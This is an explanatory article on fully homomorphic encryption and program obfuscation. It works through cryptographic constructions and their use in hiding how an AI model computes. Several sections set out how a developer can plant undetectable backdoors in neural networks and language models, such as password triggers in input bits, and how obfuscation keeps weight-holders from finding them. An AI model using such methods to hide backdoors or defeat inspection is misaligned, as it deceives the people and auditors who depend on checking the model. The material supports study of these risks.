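# Hiding what an AI model computes with fully homomorphic encryption and program obfuscation

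## What are homomorphic encryption, obfuscation and backdoors?

Fully homomorphic encryption and program obfuscation are cryptographic techniques for hiding parts of a computation from whoever runs it. Homomorphic encryption hides the data and the results. For example, a cloud provider can run a program on a customer's medical records without seeing the records or the result, because both stay encrypted and only the customer has the key. Obfuscation hides how the program works. Whoever runs it can choose the inputs and read the unencrypted outputs, but can't understand the code.

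Both techniques apply to AI because a trained model is a program, often a valuable one, and its owner may want other people to use it without learning how it works. The same concealment could help a developer who builds a secret mechanism, called a backdoor, into a model before selling it, because a buyer who cannot understand how the model works will have trouble checking for one.

### Computing on encrypted bits

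The theory treats programs as Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates without loops, in which each wire carries a bit and each gate computes AND, OR or NOT. The circuit's size is its number of gates. A program that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit of roughly T·log T gates at most, so the circuit's size is not much larger than the program's running time.

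A fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme consists of four algorithms. Key generation produces a public key and a secret key. Encryption uses the public key to turn a bit into a ciphertext. Evaluation takes a circuit and ciphertexts of its inputs and, without the secret key, produces a ciphertext of the circuit's output. Decryption recovers the output with the secret key. The scheme must handle every circuit, and the output ciphertext must be no larger, and no slower to decrypt, than one produced directly by encryption. Without this limit on size and decryption time, the evaluator could return the input ciphertexts with a copy of the circuit, and the holder of the secret key would have to decrypt them and run the circuit.

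A scheme that Craig Gentry and three colleagues built from whole numbers shows how to compute a gate on encrypted bits. The secret key is an odd number p, here 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the key holder picks a small number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of p. The small number is called the ciphertext's noise. Encrypting 1 with noise 5 might give 5 + 83 × 1,001 = 83,088, and encrypting 0 with noise 4 might give 4 + 47 × 1,001 = 47,051. The worker, who does not know p, computes an AND gate by multiplying the ciphertexts, which gives 3,909,373,488. The key holder divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 20, which is even, so the decrypted bit is 0, the correct value of 1 AND 0. Adding the ciphertexts instead gives 130,139. Its remainder is 9, which is odd, so the decrypted bit is 1, the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits. Addition and multiplication are enough for any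 circuit, because NOT x is 1 − x and OR can be built from AND and NOT.

The key in this example is so small that anyone could break the encryption. In a real instance, p is thousands of bits long. An eavesdropper sees only numbers near multiples of p, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover p from them. To make a public key, the owner publishes a list of encryptions of zero, and anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding it to a random selection from the list. The selection must be random because if each bit had only one ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt a 0 and compare the result with an intercepted ciphertext.

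Each AND multiplies the noise along with the bits, and too much noise makes decryption fail. If four copies of the ciphertext of 1 above are ANDed together, the noise becomes 5⁴ = 625, which is more than half of 1,001. Decryption measures the signed distance to the nearest multiple of p, which is now −376. Because that number is even, the key holder reads 0 where the answer is 1.

Gentry's 2009 scheme was the first to evaluate circuits of any depth, using a technique called bootstrapping. Before the noise grows too large, the worker runs the scheme's decryption circuit homomorphically on an encrypted copy of the secret key, which produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise. The owner 

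publishes this copy encrypted under the secret key's own public key, and the assumption that the scheme stays secure when they do so is called circular security. For most schemes nobody has found an attack that exploits the circular copy, but proving that none exists is typically difficult. An owner unwilling to assume circular security can instead publish a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the length of the chain then limits the depth of the circuit. This is called *leveled* homomorphic encryption, and it supports only a number of successive operations fixed in advance.

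### Hiding a program that anyone can run

The aim of obfuscation is to compile programs into "unintelligible ones while preserving functionality" (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*). Ideally, the obfuscated code would reveal nothing beyond what running it reveals. This ideal, called black-box obfuscation, is provably impossible in general, so cryptographers work with a weaker definition.

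An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is an efficient randomized algorithm that takes a circuit C, together with a number λ, the security parameter, which sets how strong the protection should be. It returns another circuit, iO(C). Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, state two conditions for it:

- *Completeness.* For every input x, the obfuscated circuit gives exactly the output C(x).
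- *Indistinguishability.* If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then iO(C₀) and iO(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable.

Circuits A and B both compute the XOR of two bits. A computes it as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)", and B as "(x or y) and (not x or not y)". Each has five gates, but their internal wires carry different values.

| x | y | A: x and not y | A: y and not x | **A's output** | B: x or y | B: not x or not y | **B's output** |
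|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | **0** |

Someone who receives an obfuscation of A or of B can run it on all four inputs and will learn that it computes XOR. What they cannot work out is which of the two designs the author started from. (If one design had fewer gates, the author could pad it with gates that do nothing.)

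One simple but slow way to meet the definition is to list all circuits in alphabetical order and replace C with the first one that computes the same function. A and B then become the same circuit, which keeps no trace of the original design. This search takes far too long for any interesting circuit, so the challenge is to get a comparable effect efficiently. Jain and colleagues showed how to do this if four well-studied problems are hard enough.

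The guarantee applies only to pairs of circuits that agree on every input. If two circuits differ on even one input, the definition alone does not ensure that their obfuscations are hard to tell apart, so proving this requires an additional argument.

### What "cannot tell apart" means

Imagine a test that receives a sample, drawn either from source P or from source Q, and answers 1 or 0. Its *advantage* is the gap between how often it answers 1 on samples from P and how often it does so on samples from Q:

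|Pr[test answers 1 on a sample from P] − Pr[test answers 1 on a sample from Q]|

A test has advantage zero if it ignores its sample and advantage one if it always identifies the source correctly. P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has negligible advantage. An efficient test may use randomness, and its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial, it is smaller than one over that polynomial once λ is large enough. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. Cryptographers use this definition because a negligible chance of success stays negligible when an attacker tries polynomially many times.

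The definition has two limits. A test with unlimited time could still tell the sources apart easily. The definition also describes only what happens as λ grows, so it doesn't establish how hard the sources are to tell apart at a particular key length. For example, 1/2^λ stays below 1/λ¹⁰ only from λ = 59 onward.

Proofs in this area usually have to show that two sources, P and Q, are indistinguishable when no single assumption implies it. The *hybrid argument* does this through a chain of sources H₀, H₁, …, H_t, where H₀ is P, H_t is Q, and each source differs from the next in one small respect. The cryptographer then justifies each step separately. A test's advantage in telling P from Q is at most the sum of its advantages over the steps. If there are 1,000 steps and no efficient test has an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on any of them, then no efficient test can tell P from Q with an advantage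 above about 2⁻⁹⁰. It also follows that a test that tells P from Q with advantage ε must tell some neighbouring pair apart with advantage at least ε/t, and so breaks the assumption behind that step.

iO can also help with programs that compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues need to show that an obfuscated clean model looks like an obfuscated model with a backdoor, though the two behave differently on some inputs. They do this in two steps, using an intermediate program. One step replaces a string that only looks random with a truly random one, a change no efficient test can detect. The other step swaps two circuits that, except with negligible probability, agree on every input, so iO applies.

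### A neural network as a circuit

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over many layers. In theory these are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, so logic gates can carry out every operation.

Adding two bits takes an XOR for the sum digit, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and an AND for the carry. Chains of such adders add longer numbers. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, and then a series of additions. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. To compute it, the circuit inverts the bit that marks a number as negative and ANDs the result with every other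 bit of the number. A network that performs a billion eight-bit multiplications needs 64 billion AND gates, not counting those used for the additions.

Kalavasis and colleagues bound the error that rounding introduces. Their bound applies to a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose output changes by at most L·d when every input changes by at most d. The circuit takes the first k binary digits of each input, and its output bits form a binary fraction. This fraction differs from the network's output by at most L/2^k, which is less than 0.00001 when L = 10 and k = 20. The circuit's size grows only polynomially with the size of the network, the number of inputs and k.

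A language model's inputs don't need rounding, because text is already discrete. The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite list, and each token can be represented by its own string of bits with a single 1. The model writes by predicting one token at a time, so producing a paragraph means running the circuit once for each token.

A circuit can also be converted back into a network. A unit that outputs 1 when x + y − 1.5 is at least zero, and 0 otherwise, is an AND gate; changing 1.5 to 0.5 makes it an OR gate. Kalavasis and colleagues give a procedure for converting a circuit into a network with ReLU units, again with a bounded error. A developer can therefore turn a network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and release the result as a network with an ordinary architecture and weights, though a reader won't be able to interpret the weights.

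### The bank and its loan model

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. Before using the model, the bank tests it on past applications withheld from the firm, and it does well. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could sell this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

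A *backdoor* is a hidden change to a model that gives whoever holds a secret key control over the model's output on inputs of their choice. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a pair of algorithms. *Backdoor* replaces honest training and produces a model and a key. *Activate* takes an ordinary input x and the key and returns a *trigger*, a new input x′ that differs from x by no more than a set amount and on which the model gives the opposite answer. Activate can turn almost any input into a trigger, so the attacker does not need to start from a special one.

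The crudest kind of backdoor is triggered by a password. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that checks whether the least significant bits of the input contain a fixed string. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker has encoded next to the string. Otherwise it behaves normally. If the password is 128 bits long and the least significant bits of real applications are effectively random, the chance that any of 10,000 test cases contains it is about 3 in 10³⁵, so testing for accuracy will almost certainly not expose the backdoor.

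Whether the bank can find the password in some other way depends on its access to the model. With *black-box access* it can only submit applications and look at the decisions, and it would have to guess all 128 bits. With *white-box access* it holds the full architecture and all the weights. It can then read the code, notice the comparison with a fixed string, and even copy the password and use it. (In the wider literature on attacks, the two terms often describe what the attacker can see. Goldwasser and colleagues apply them to the person looking for the backdoor, and the bank is that person here.)

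Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable when, given a stated kind of access, no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. The password fails that standard under white-box access, so the bank has good reason to insist on the weights. If the firm delivers an obfuscated model, the bank still has white-box access, since it holds every weight, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe what it can do with those weights as roughly comparable to what black-box access would allow.

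## Does assuming indistinguishability obfuscation also give fully homomorphic encryption?

Assuming iO alone does not give FHE, because iO could exist even if no other cryptography did. *Obfuscation of Probabilistic Circuits and Applications* (Canetti, Lin and colleagues, 2015) shows that adding one-way functions and a re-randomizable encryption scheme is enough. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on random inputs except with negligible probability. A re-randomizable encryption scheme lets anyone turn a ciphertext into a fresh-looking one with the same content.

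Their proof assumes that the obfuscator and the one-way function are *sub-exponentially* secure, meaning that an efficient attacker's advantage is at most 2^(−λ^ε) for some constant ε between 0 and 1. For example, with ε = 1/2 and λ = 10,000, the limit is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The construction gives FHE for circuits of any depth, and Canetti and colleagues say it was the first such scheme that did not assume circular security.

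### Why iO alone gives no cryptography

Suppose P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Then one-way functions cannot exist, because finding an x with f(x) = y is such a problem. But iO does exist, because the slow alphabetical search from the previous section becomes fast.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would rule out this case. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (2014), proved that iO gives one-way functions if NP contains a problem that is hard in the worst case, meaning that every efficient randomized algorithm fails on some instance at every large enough input length. This is a weak assumption, since the hard instances may be rare and nobody needs to know how to find them.

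The proof is short if the obfuscated circuit always computes the same function as the original. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the obfuscation of Z produced with random choices r. Suppose that some algorithm can invert f. We can then use it to decide whether a given formula C ever outputs 1, which is as hard as any problem in NP. We pad C to the size of Z, obfuscate it, and run the algorithm on the result.

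- If C never outputs 1, it computes the same function as Z. The two obfuscations are then indistinguishable, so the inverter succeeds about as often as it does on Z.
- If C outputs 1 on some input, so does its obfuscation. No choice of r turns Z into such a circuit, so the inverter has nothing to find and always fails.

The solver repeats this multiple times and checks whether the inverter ever succeeds. An obfuscator that occasionally changes a program's function would invalidate the reasoning in the second case. Komargodski and colleagues handle such obfuscators with a longer argument, in which they obfuscate twice and estimate how many random strings produce the same result.

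iO and one-way functions together give public-key encryption and much else, but nobody has derived FHE from these two alone.

### An obfuscated NAND gate

A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone, so someone who can compute NAND on ciphertexts can evaluate any circuit on them. The obvious way to allow this is to publish an obfuscated program that contains the secret key, decrypts two ciphertexts, computes the NAND of the two bits and encrypts the result.

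Canetti and colleagues do this with a separate key pair for each layer of the circuit, from (pk₀, sk₀) to (pk_L, sk_L). The program for layer i, which they call Prog, contains sk_{i−1} and pk_i. It takes two ciphertexts under pk_{i−1} and returns one under pk_i. The owner encrypts the inputs under pk₀ and decrypts the results with sk_L.

One suitable encryption scheme was published by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1984. Its public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes. If both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the scheme can encrypt 0 as r² mod N for a random r, and 1 as −r² mod N. Someone who knows one of the primes decrypts by checking whether the ciphertext is a square modulo that prime. Nobody knows an efficient way to decrypt without the primes. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the XOR of their bits, but the scheme has no operation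 for NAND.

Let N be 7 × 11 = 77 at level 0 and 19 × 23 = 437 at level 1. The owner encrypts 1 with r = 5, which gives −25 mod 77 = 52, and encrypts 0 with r = 6, which gives 36. The evaluator feeds 52 and 36 to the obfuscated program, which then does the following:

1. It divides 52 by 7 and gets a remainder of 3. The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 52 decrypts to 1.
2. It divides 36 by 7 and gets a remainder of 1, so 36 decrypts to 0.
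3. It computes 1 NAND 0 = 1.
4. It picks r = 10 and outputs −100 mod 437 = 337, an encryption of 1 at level 1.

The evaluator sees only 52, 36 and 337, and can pass 337 on to the program for the next layer.

The program has to choose r itself and keep it secret. An evaluator who knew that r was 10 could compute both 100 and −100 mod 437, see which of them was the output, and learn the bit. The definition of ordinary iO covers only programs that make no random choices, so Canetti and colleagues define *probabilistic* indistinguishability obfuscation (pIO). A pIO obfuscator turns a randomized program into a deterministic one whose output on each input looks like a random sample from the original's outputs. If two programs' outputs are indistinguishable on every input, even if they are not equal, the programs' obfuscations must also be indistinguishable.

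### Taking the secret keys out of the proof

The published programs contain secret keys, so Canetti and colleagues have to show that an attacker cannot learn the keys. In the proof, they replace each program with one called tProg, which contains no secret key. It ignores its two inputs and always outputs a fresh encryption of 0. tProg would be useless to an evaluator and is never published.

The replacement starts at the last layer, L. None of the published programs contains sk_L, so an attacker cannot tell an encryption of the correct answer under pk_L from an encryption of 0. If pIO is secure, the attacker then can't tell an obfuscation of Prog from an obfuscation of tProg either. After tProg replaces Prog at layer L, no program contains sk_{L−1}, so the same argument applies to layer L−1, and so on down to layer 1. At the end, the programs contain only public keys, and the attacker has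 to break an ordinary ciphertext under pk₀. By the hybrid argument, anyone who can read the owner's data in the real scheme can either break the underlying encryption or detect one of the replacements.

This argument could not start if all layers shared a single key, because the last program would contain the key that protects its own output. The owner would again have to assume something like circular security.

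### Why the advantage must be below 1/X

An attacker can sometimes tell two obfuscated programs apart even if the original programs are "indistinguishable on every input". Suppose one program always outputs 0, and another outputs 1 on a single random string s and 0 everywhere else. The two almost certainly agree on any input chosen before s. But an attacker who is also given s can run the obfuscated program on it and see which program it is. No obfuscator can prevent this without changing what the program computes.

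The version of pIO that Canetti and colleagues can build therefore covers only pairs of programs that are much harder to tell apart. If the programs may differ on X inputs, an attacker's advantage in telling their outputs apart on any one input must be a negligible fraction of 1/X. This requirement can't be relaxed much. If the second program outputs 1 on s only one time in a thousand, the attacker's advantage on a fixed input falls to about 1/(1,000·X), but running the program on s still distinguishes the two programs one time in a thousand.

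The NAND program takes two ciphertexts. If each is 1,000 bits long, there are X = 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The proof changes the program's answer on one input at a time, so it has 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps, and the attacker's advantages over these steps add up. If the advantage at each step is at most 2⁻²¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the advantage at each step is only known to be at most 2⁻¹²⁸, which is small by ordinary standards, the bound on the total is 2¹⁸⁷². That bound gives no assurance, because an advantage can never exceed 1.

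Stronger encryption would not solve the problem, because it makes the ciphertexts longer and so increases X. For example, if k-bit ciphertexts limit the advantage to 2^(−√k), reducing it to 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ requires ciphertexts of 4 million bits. The program for the next layer then has 8 million bits of input, so its output ciphertext must be 64 trillion bits long.

Canetti and colleagues get around this by using re-randomizable encryption and what they call a trapdoor key. The honest public key for a layer is a pair of ciphertexts, the first encrypting 0 and the second encrypting 1. To encrypt a bit, the program picks the matching ciphertext and re-randomizes it. In the trapdoor key, both ciphertexts encrypt 0. An attacker can't tell the two kinds of key apart without breaking the underlying encryption. Under the trapdoor key, an "encryption of 1" is really another encryption of 0, so if re-randomization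 is perfect, encryptions of 0 and "encryptions of 1" have exactly the same distribution. The advantage in telling them apart is then zero, which is below 1/X however large X is.

In the example, the honest key at level 1 could be the pair (16, 428), since 16 = 4² and 428 = −3² mod 437. The trapdoor key could be (16, 49), where both numbers are squares. Re-randomizing means multiplying by a random square, which turns either 16 or 49 into a uniformly random square modulo 437. Even someone who knows that 437 = 19 × 23 therefore cannot tell which of the two the program started from.

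At each layer, the proof now replaces the honest key with a trapdoor key and then replaces Prog with tProg. Only the change of key relies on the security of the encryption scheme. It happens once per layer, so an ordinary negligible advantage is enough. In the 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps that follow, the two ciphertexts have identical distributions, so the encryption adds nothing to the total advantage.

Canetti and colleagues describe two other combinations of encryption and obfuscation that would give leveled homomorphic encryption. Both allow a wider choice of encryption schemes but need a kind of pIO that nobody has derived from iO.

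| Encryption scheme | When pIO must hide the difference between two programs | Status of this pIO |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly re-randomizable, such as Goldwasser–Micali or ElGamal | The advantage on each input fixed in advance is well below 1/X | Follows from sub-exponentially secure iO and one-way functions |
| Lossy, meaning that a fake key makes encryptions of 0 and 1 almost identical | The outputs look alike even on inputs chosen with unlimited computing power | Conjectured |
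| Any secure public-key scheme | The outputs look alike on inputs that an efficient attacker chooses after seeing both programs | Implausible in general, though possible for these particular programs |

### Getting random choices from a punctured key

The pIO in the first row still has to be built from ordinary iO. Canetti and colleagues use a pseudorandom function (PRF), which takes a key K and an input x and returns a value that looks random to anyone without K. The program computes PRF(K, x) on its input x and uses the result in place of coin tosses. This makes the program deterministic, so ordinary iO can obfuscate it with K inside.

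The proof requires this function to be *puncturable*. Someone who holds K can produce a punctured key that computes the function on every input except one, i. The value at i still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

A standard construction, due to Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, does this with a tree. A pseudorandom generator stretches K into two new seeds, labelled 0 and 1, then stretches each of these into two more, and so on. With three-bit inputs the tree has eight leaves. The function's value at 101 is the leaf reached by computing seed 1, then 10, then 101. The key punctured at 101 consists of the seeds 0, 11 and 100. These are enough to compute the other seven leaves, but they reveal nothing useful about the value at 101. For 2,000-bit inputs, the punctured key contains 2,000 seeds. Since one-way functions give pseudorandom generators, they also give puncturable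 functions.

Suppose the proof has reached input i and needs to change the program's answer there from that of program A to that of program B. It goes through these steps:

1. It punctures the key at i and stores A's answer for i directly in the program. The program still gives the same output on every input, so iO hides the change.
2. It recomputes the stored answer using truly random choices instead of PRF(K, i). The punctured key does not help an attacker notice.
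3. It replaces the stored answer with one from B. In the NAND construction, A and B are Prog and tProg under a trapdoor key, so both answers have the same distribution.
4. It reverses the first two steps, so that the program again uses the full key but now answers as B does on input i.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 each give the attacker a small advantage, and the proof repeats them for all 2²⁰⁰⁰ inputs. The attacker's advantage against the obfuscator and the pseudorandom function must therefore also be well below 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is why the theorem assumes sub-exponential security. Unlike with the encryption scheme, a larger security parameter helps here, because a longer K does not make the ciphertexts longer. But the parameter becomes very large. With ε = 1/2, an advantage of 2⁻²¹⁰⁰ requires λ = 2,100², or about 4.4 million.

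### From leveled to fully homomorphic encryption

So far the owner publishes one program per layer, which fixes the maximum depth in advance. Canetti and colleagues remove this limit by having the owner publish a single obfuscated program that generates the others. Given a number i, it derives the key pairs for levels i−1 and i from a puncturable function with a secret seed, builds the NAND program for layer i, obfuscates it and outputs the result. The evaluator runs the generator once for each layer of the circuit. The owner keeps the seed, which is enough to recompute the secret key for any level.

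The generator only has to be large enough to handle the number i, so it can cover far more levels than anyone could list. If λ = 1,024, it could cover 2^((log₂ λ)²) = 2¹⁰⁰ levels. There is still a last level, but no circuit that anyone can run is deep enough to reach it. Each level's key still appears only in the program that encrypts under the next level's key, so the owner doesn't need circular security. The security proof needs another long hybrid argument, with a number of steps proportional to the number of levels. An attacker's advantage against each of the encryption scheme, the obfuscator and the pseudorandom function must therefore be well below 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is much less demanding than the 1/2²⁰⁰⁰ of the previous stage.

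The same technique works for any leveled scheme whose decryption circuit depth does not depend on the number of levels. The generator then outputs an encryption of each level's secret key under the next level's public key, which the evaluator uses for bootstrapping. Many known lattice-based schemes have this property. Starting from one of them removes the need for re-randomizable encryption and the obfuscated NAND gate, leaving only iO and one-way functions with slightly better than polynomial security.

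### Could iO and one-way functions be enough?

There is good evidence that the usual techniques cannot build FHE from iO and one-way functions alone, without the separate encryption scheme. The evidence comes from collision-resistant hash functions, which shorten their input but make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output.

In *Sufficient Conditions for Collision-Resistant Hashing* (2005), Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed that homomorphic encryption gives a collision-resistant hash function, even if the encryption supports only addition. In the version for single bits, the designer picks a secret random matrix M with 128 rows and publishes an encryption of each entry. To hash a string of bits x, anyone can use the homomorphic property to compute encryptions of the 128 bits of M·x. If each ciphertext is 1,000 bits long, the output is 128,000 bits long, so the function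 shortens any input longer than that.

Suppose someone finds two inputs x and x′ with the same hash. The ciphertexts are equal, so they decrypt to the same values, and M·(x − x′) = 0. A vector chosen without knowledge of M satisfies this equation with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Anyone who can reliably find such a vector has learned something about M from its encryption, and so has broken the encryption scheme.

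Asharov and Segev (2015), in *Limits on the Power of Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption*, proved that no fully black-box construction gives collision-resistant hashing from iO, unless it loses an exponential amount of security. A construction is fully black-box if it only runs its building blocks, without using their code, and its security proof only runs the attacker. Asharov and Segev relax this definition to allow obfuscating programs that contain the code of a pseudorandom function, and treat only the obfuscator itself as a black box. Without this change, the definition would exclude nearly everything that cryptographers do with iO, since they routinely obfuscate such programs. The result covers punctured keys and sub-exponential assumptions, and still holds when one-way functions are available alongside iO. No construction of FHE can exist within these limits,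 because it would also give collision-resistant hashing.

*Structure vs. Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens* (Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, 2016) shows a similar barrier for re-randomizable encryption. The argument uses a problem in which the solver receives two programs that produce random outputs and must decide whether their output distributions are close together or far apart. Re-randomizable encryption makes it easy to generate hard instances of this problem. Given two ciphertexts, the instance is the pair of programs that re-randomize them. Their output distributions are nearly the same if the ciphertexts contain the same bit and far apart if they do not, so solving the instance would break the encryption. Homomorphic encryption also gives hard instances. Bitansky and colleagues prove that no fully black-box reduction can obtain hard instances from iO, even with the help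 of one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that map each input to a different output of the same length.

So a cleverer proof of the same kind is unlikely to remove the need for the extra encryption scheme in the 2015 theorem. But neither result shows that iO and one-way functions could exist without FHE. Both results also leave a gap, because they treat the obfuscator as a black box, while the generator in the previous subsection contains the obfuscator's own code and is itself obfuscated. Cryptographers already use techniques that fall outside these barriers, and somebody may find a way to use them here.

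There is a barrier in the other direction too. *Lower Bounds on Obfuscation from All-or-Nothing* rules out constructions of iO from FHE under standard complexity assumptions, even if they feed a primitive's own code back into it. (FHE can help to extend iO from simple circuits to all circuits, but some form of iO has to be there first.)

### What iO itself rests on

All this assumes that iO exists. Before 2020 every construction relied on at least one assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these. The four assumptions of Jain and colleagues already had other uses in cryptography, and the construction needs each of them in a sub-exponential form:

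- *Diffie–Hellman with a bilinear map (SXDH).* The setting is two groups linked by a map that can multiply hidden exponents once. In either group, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- *Learning with errors (LWE).* Multiply a secret vector by a public random matrix, modulo a large number, and add a small error to every entry. The result looks random. This is provably hard if a certain lattice problem is hard in the worst case.
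- *Learning parity with noise (LPN) over a large field.* This resembles LWE, but most entries have no error at all and the few remaining errors can be of any size. The best known attacks take sub-exponential time.
- *A very simple pseudorandom generator.* It stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) bits for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

The list of assumptions has since become shorter. *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, by Branco, Döttling and colleagues, recounts that Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed the LWE assumption, and that a 2024 paper replaced the simple generator with a sparse version of LPN. All of these constructions still use bilinear maps, so none would be secure against a large quantum computer.

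Lattice problems are the natural candidates for a replacement, since no efficient quantum attack on LWE is known. Branco and colleagues start with obfuscation that works only for programs whose outputs look random. They build it from LWE and evasive LWE, an assumption introduced in 2022, and give two ways to extend it to iO. One adds bilinear maps, which loses the resistance to quantum computers. The other uses only lattices, but its security proof holds only in an idealized model where all parties have access to a perfect version of a pseudorandom function. A real function might have weaknesses that the proof does not cover.

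Evasive LWE also calls for some caution. Branco and colleagues use it to prove that a strong form of their obfuscation exists for every program whose outputs look random, but they also present a contrived program for which this strong form is impossible. Both results can hardly be correct if evasive LWE is true in full generality, so it probably has to be restricted to more natural cases. The contrived program does not rule out the weaker form that iO and FHE require, but Branco and colleagues build the weaker form from the stronger one.

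FHE needs less than this, because the weaker form of obfuscation and LWE together give FHE without circular security. LWE alone gives leveled homomorphic encryption, and it gives full FHE if the owner also assumes circular security. The four assumptions of 2020 include LWE, so anyone who accepts them already accepts leveled homomorphic encryption. iO only adds a way to remove the depth limit without assuming circular security.

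The shorter list omits LWE but includes Diffie–Hellman problems, which also support re-randomizable encryption in the style of ElGamal. The 2015 construction can therefore offer something new, which is FHE that does not depend on lattices. This would be valuable if someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems, but until then an engineer who needs FHE has no reason to get it from iO.

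## How can the two be combined so that a model runs but cannot be read?

With FHE alone, a developer can encrypt a model's weights and let a customer compute on them, but the answer is also encrypted. The developer must also provide a way to decrypt the answer without decrypting the weights. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) does this with an obfuscated program that contains the secret key and checks how the customer computed a ciphertext before decrypting it.

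### Encrypting the model instead of the input

FHE normally encrypts the input and leaves the program readable. To encrypt the program instead, the developer needs a *universal circuit* U, which takes an input x and a description of any circuit C up to some maximum size, and outputs C(x). The developer encrypts the description of C. The customer chooses x and evaluates U homomorphically on x and the encrypted description, which produces an encryption of C(x).

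The description lists each gate of C with its type and the two earlier wires it reads. U has one slot per gate and uses selectors to connect the slots. A selector uses a description bit s to choose between wires a and b by computing (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b). If every slot could choose directly among all earlier wires, a circuit with G gates would need about G² selectors. In 1976, Leslie Valiant found a layout that needs only a constant multiple of G·log G gates. A developer who doesn't mind revealing the architecture can use the network itself as U, with the weights as inputs.

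Take a toy loan classifier with two inputs. The bit x₁ is 1 if the applicant has defaulted before, and x₂ is 1 if their income is high enough. The classifier has three binary weights, and each one flips a bit if it is 1 and leaves it alone if it is 0. Both w₁ and w₂ act on x₁, in successive layers, while w₃ acts on x₂. The classifier approves the loan if both resulting bits are 1:

U(w, x) = (x₁ XOR w₁ XOR w₂) AND (x₂ XOR w₃)

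Model A has the weights 1, 0 and 0, so it approves applicants who have a high enough income and no earlier default. The developer encrypts the weights with the whole-number scheme from the first section, again with the secret key 1,001, and publishes 83,088, 47,051 and 61,063. For an applicant with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the customer replaces XOR with addition and AND with multiplication:

(0 + 83,088 + 47,051) × (1 + 61,063) = 130,139 × 61,064 = 7,946,807,896

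Dividing by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 27, which is odd, so the answer is 1 and the loan is approved. But the customer doesn't know the number 1,001.

### Why a program that decrypts everything fails

The developer could put the key into an obfuscated program that decrypts whatever the customer gives it. The customer would then enter 83,088 and learn that w₁ is 1. Two more queries would reveal the other weights. Even ideal black-box obfuscation could not prevent this, because the customer only needs to run the program.

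Blocking the three published numbers wouldn't help either. The customer could add 2 to the first one and enter 83,090, which still decrypts to 1 because its remainder is 7. The program therefore has to check where a ciphertext came from, which requires more information than the ciphertext itself contains.

### Two keys and a complete record

In the construction of Garg and colleagues, the developer generates two independent FHE key pairs and encrypts the model once under each. The developer then obfuscates a program that contains both encrypted models and the secret key of the first pair, and publishes this program along with the two encrypted models and the public keys. To run the model on x, the customer does the following:

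1. Evaluate U on both encrypted models, using the same x each time.
2. Record every intermediate value of both evaluations.
3. Give x, the two results and the record to the obfuscated program.

The program checks that every entry in the record follows correctly from earlier ones, starting from x and the published ciphertexts. If any check fails, it outputs 0. Otherwise it decrypts the result under key 1 and outputs the answer.

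In the toy example, the second secret key is 1,009. The customer's record for the same applicant looks like this:

| | Under key 1 | Under key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | 83,088; 47,051; 61,063 | 52,475; 70,636; 38,344 |
| x₁ + w₁ + w₂ | 130,139 | 123,111 |
| x₂ + w₃ | 61,064 | 38,345 |
| Product of the two sums | 7,946,807,896 | 4,720,691,295 |

The program confirms the four additions and two multiplications, divides 7,946,807,896 by 1,001 to decrypt it, and outputs 1. The product under key 2 has a remainder of 39 when divided by 1,009, so it also decrypts to 1, but the program doesn't need to compute this. If a customer submits 83,088 as the final result, the program rejects it because 130,139 × 61,064 is a different number. The customer can vary only x, and the program accepts exactly one pair of results for each x.

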